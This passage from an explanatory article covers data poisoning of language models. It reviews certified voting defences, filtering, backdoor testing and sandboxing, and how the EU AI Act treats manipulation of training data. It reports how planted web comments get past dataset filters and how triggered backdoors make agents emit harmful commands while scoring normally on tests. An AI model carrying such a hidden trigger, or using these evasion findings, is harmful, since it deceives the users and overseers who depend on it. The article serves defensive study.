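Ghitu and Wicker applied their method to fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining. They divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to switch the copies' vote to a different valid tool call. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, although enough processors working in parallel could remove the delay.

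In a faster version, the team froze the first 13 layers and trained only the last three. The copies could then share most of the computation and answer about six times as fast. But accuracy fell to 54%, and the median number of changes an attacker would need fell to 163.

The same paper covers preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The models had 1 to 4 billion parameters, and 20 copies of each voted, so no certificate for a single answer could exceed nine changes. With the run-off method described earlier, the first token was certified to stay the same under nine changes on 42% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model. On average, only about one token at the start of an answer was certified against nine changes, compared with about eight against a single change.

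In tests, the vote resisted far more poison than its certified budget covers. When the team poisoned 10% of the preference data with a known attack, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models but less than 6% of the time against the vote. This is evidence that the vote resists that one attack, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to this much poison.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning or preference data. All the voters start from the same pretrained model and may inherit any backdoor in it.

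Other certificates cover even smaller parts of the pipeline:

- **Reward models.** *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies a simple model that predicts human ratings of answers, against attackers who adapt their poison as training proceeds. The proof doesn't extend to a language model that later trains on those predictions.
- **Labelled examples.** Ghitu and Wicker describe FCert, a 2024 method for classifying an input from a handful of labelled examples. It compares numerical descriptions of the examples and limits how much a given number of poisoned ones can affect the result.
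- **Retrieved documents.** Some systems look up documents before they answer. Another 2024 method has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, so that a few corrupted documents can't control the result. It covers only the documents retrieved for one question.

Interval methods worked for small image networks, but no one appears to have published a certificate that uses them for fine-tuning a language model on frozen features.

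### Defences without a proof

For the rest of the pipeline, developers have to rely on measures that make poisoning harder, easier to detect or less harmful. They can prefer trusted sources, filter the text, test the trained model for backdoors and restrict what it may do.

Ordinary filters remove low-quality text, which is a different task from finding poison. Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker who posts comments on websites by replacing comments in stored copies of pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of an open training dataset. An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, so an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to insert 250 documents. Real users' comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

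Graf and colleagues recommend treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different times. Rewriting the training text with a language model removed gibberish attacks but left about two thirds of the planted false claims.

A filter has to be very thorough if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents. A filter that catches 90% of the poison still lets through 250 of 2,500 documents. If the attacker plants 25,000, the filter must catch 99% to let through the same number. Hu and colleagues report that their more effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing.

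Testing the finished model is difficult because the tester usually doesn't know the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models almost never produced the harmful command without the trigger, and they scored about the same as clean models on standard tests (an average of 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size). Some backdoors are easier to find because the model misbehaves even without the trigger, which, according to *SilentCall*, happens when an attacker uses too much poison relative to the clean data.

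Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it few permissions and require human approval for risky commands. These measures can limit the harm from an undiscovered backdoor, but they don't show that the model is free of one. They also offer less protection when the harmful output is a biased recommendation, which can look like any other answer.

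### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, mentions data poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 5 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data or of pretrained components. The law does not require a certificate or specify how many poisoned examples a system must withstand.

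This duty does not apply yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The rules for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI that forms part of regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The delay is meant to leave time for technical standards, and companies that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law.

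Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, so it doesn't automatically apply to every large language model. General-purpose models with "systemic risk" have separate requirements under Article 55 (see the legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). A bank that builds a high-risk credit-scoring system on someone else's language model may therefore have to guard against poisoning in a model whose training data it has never seen.
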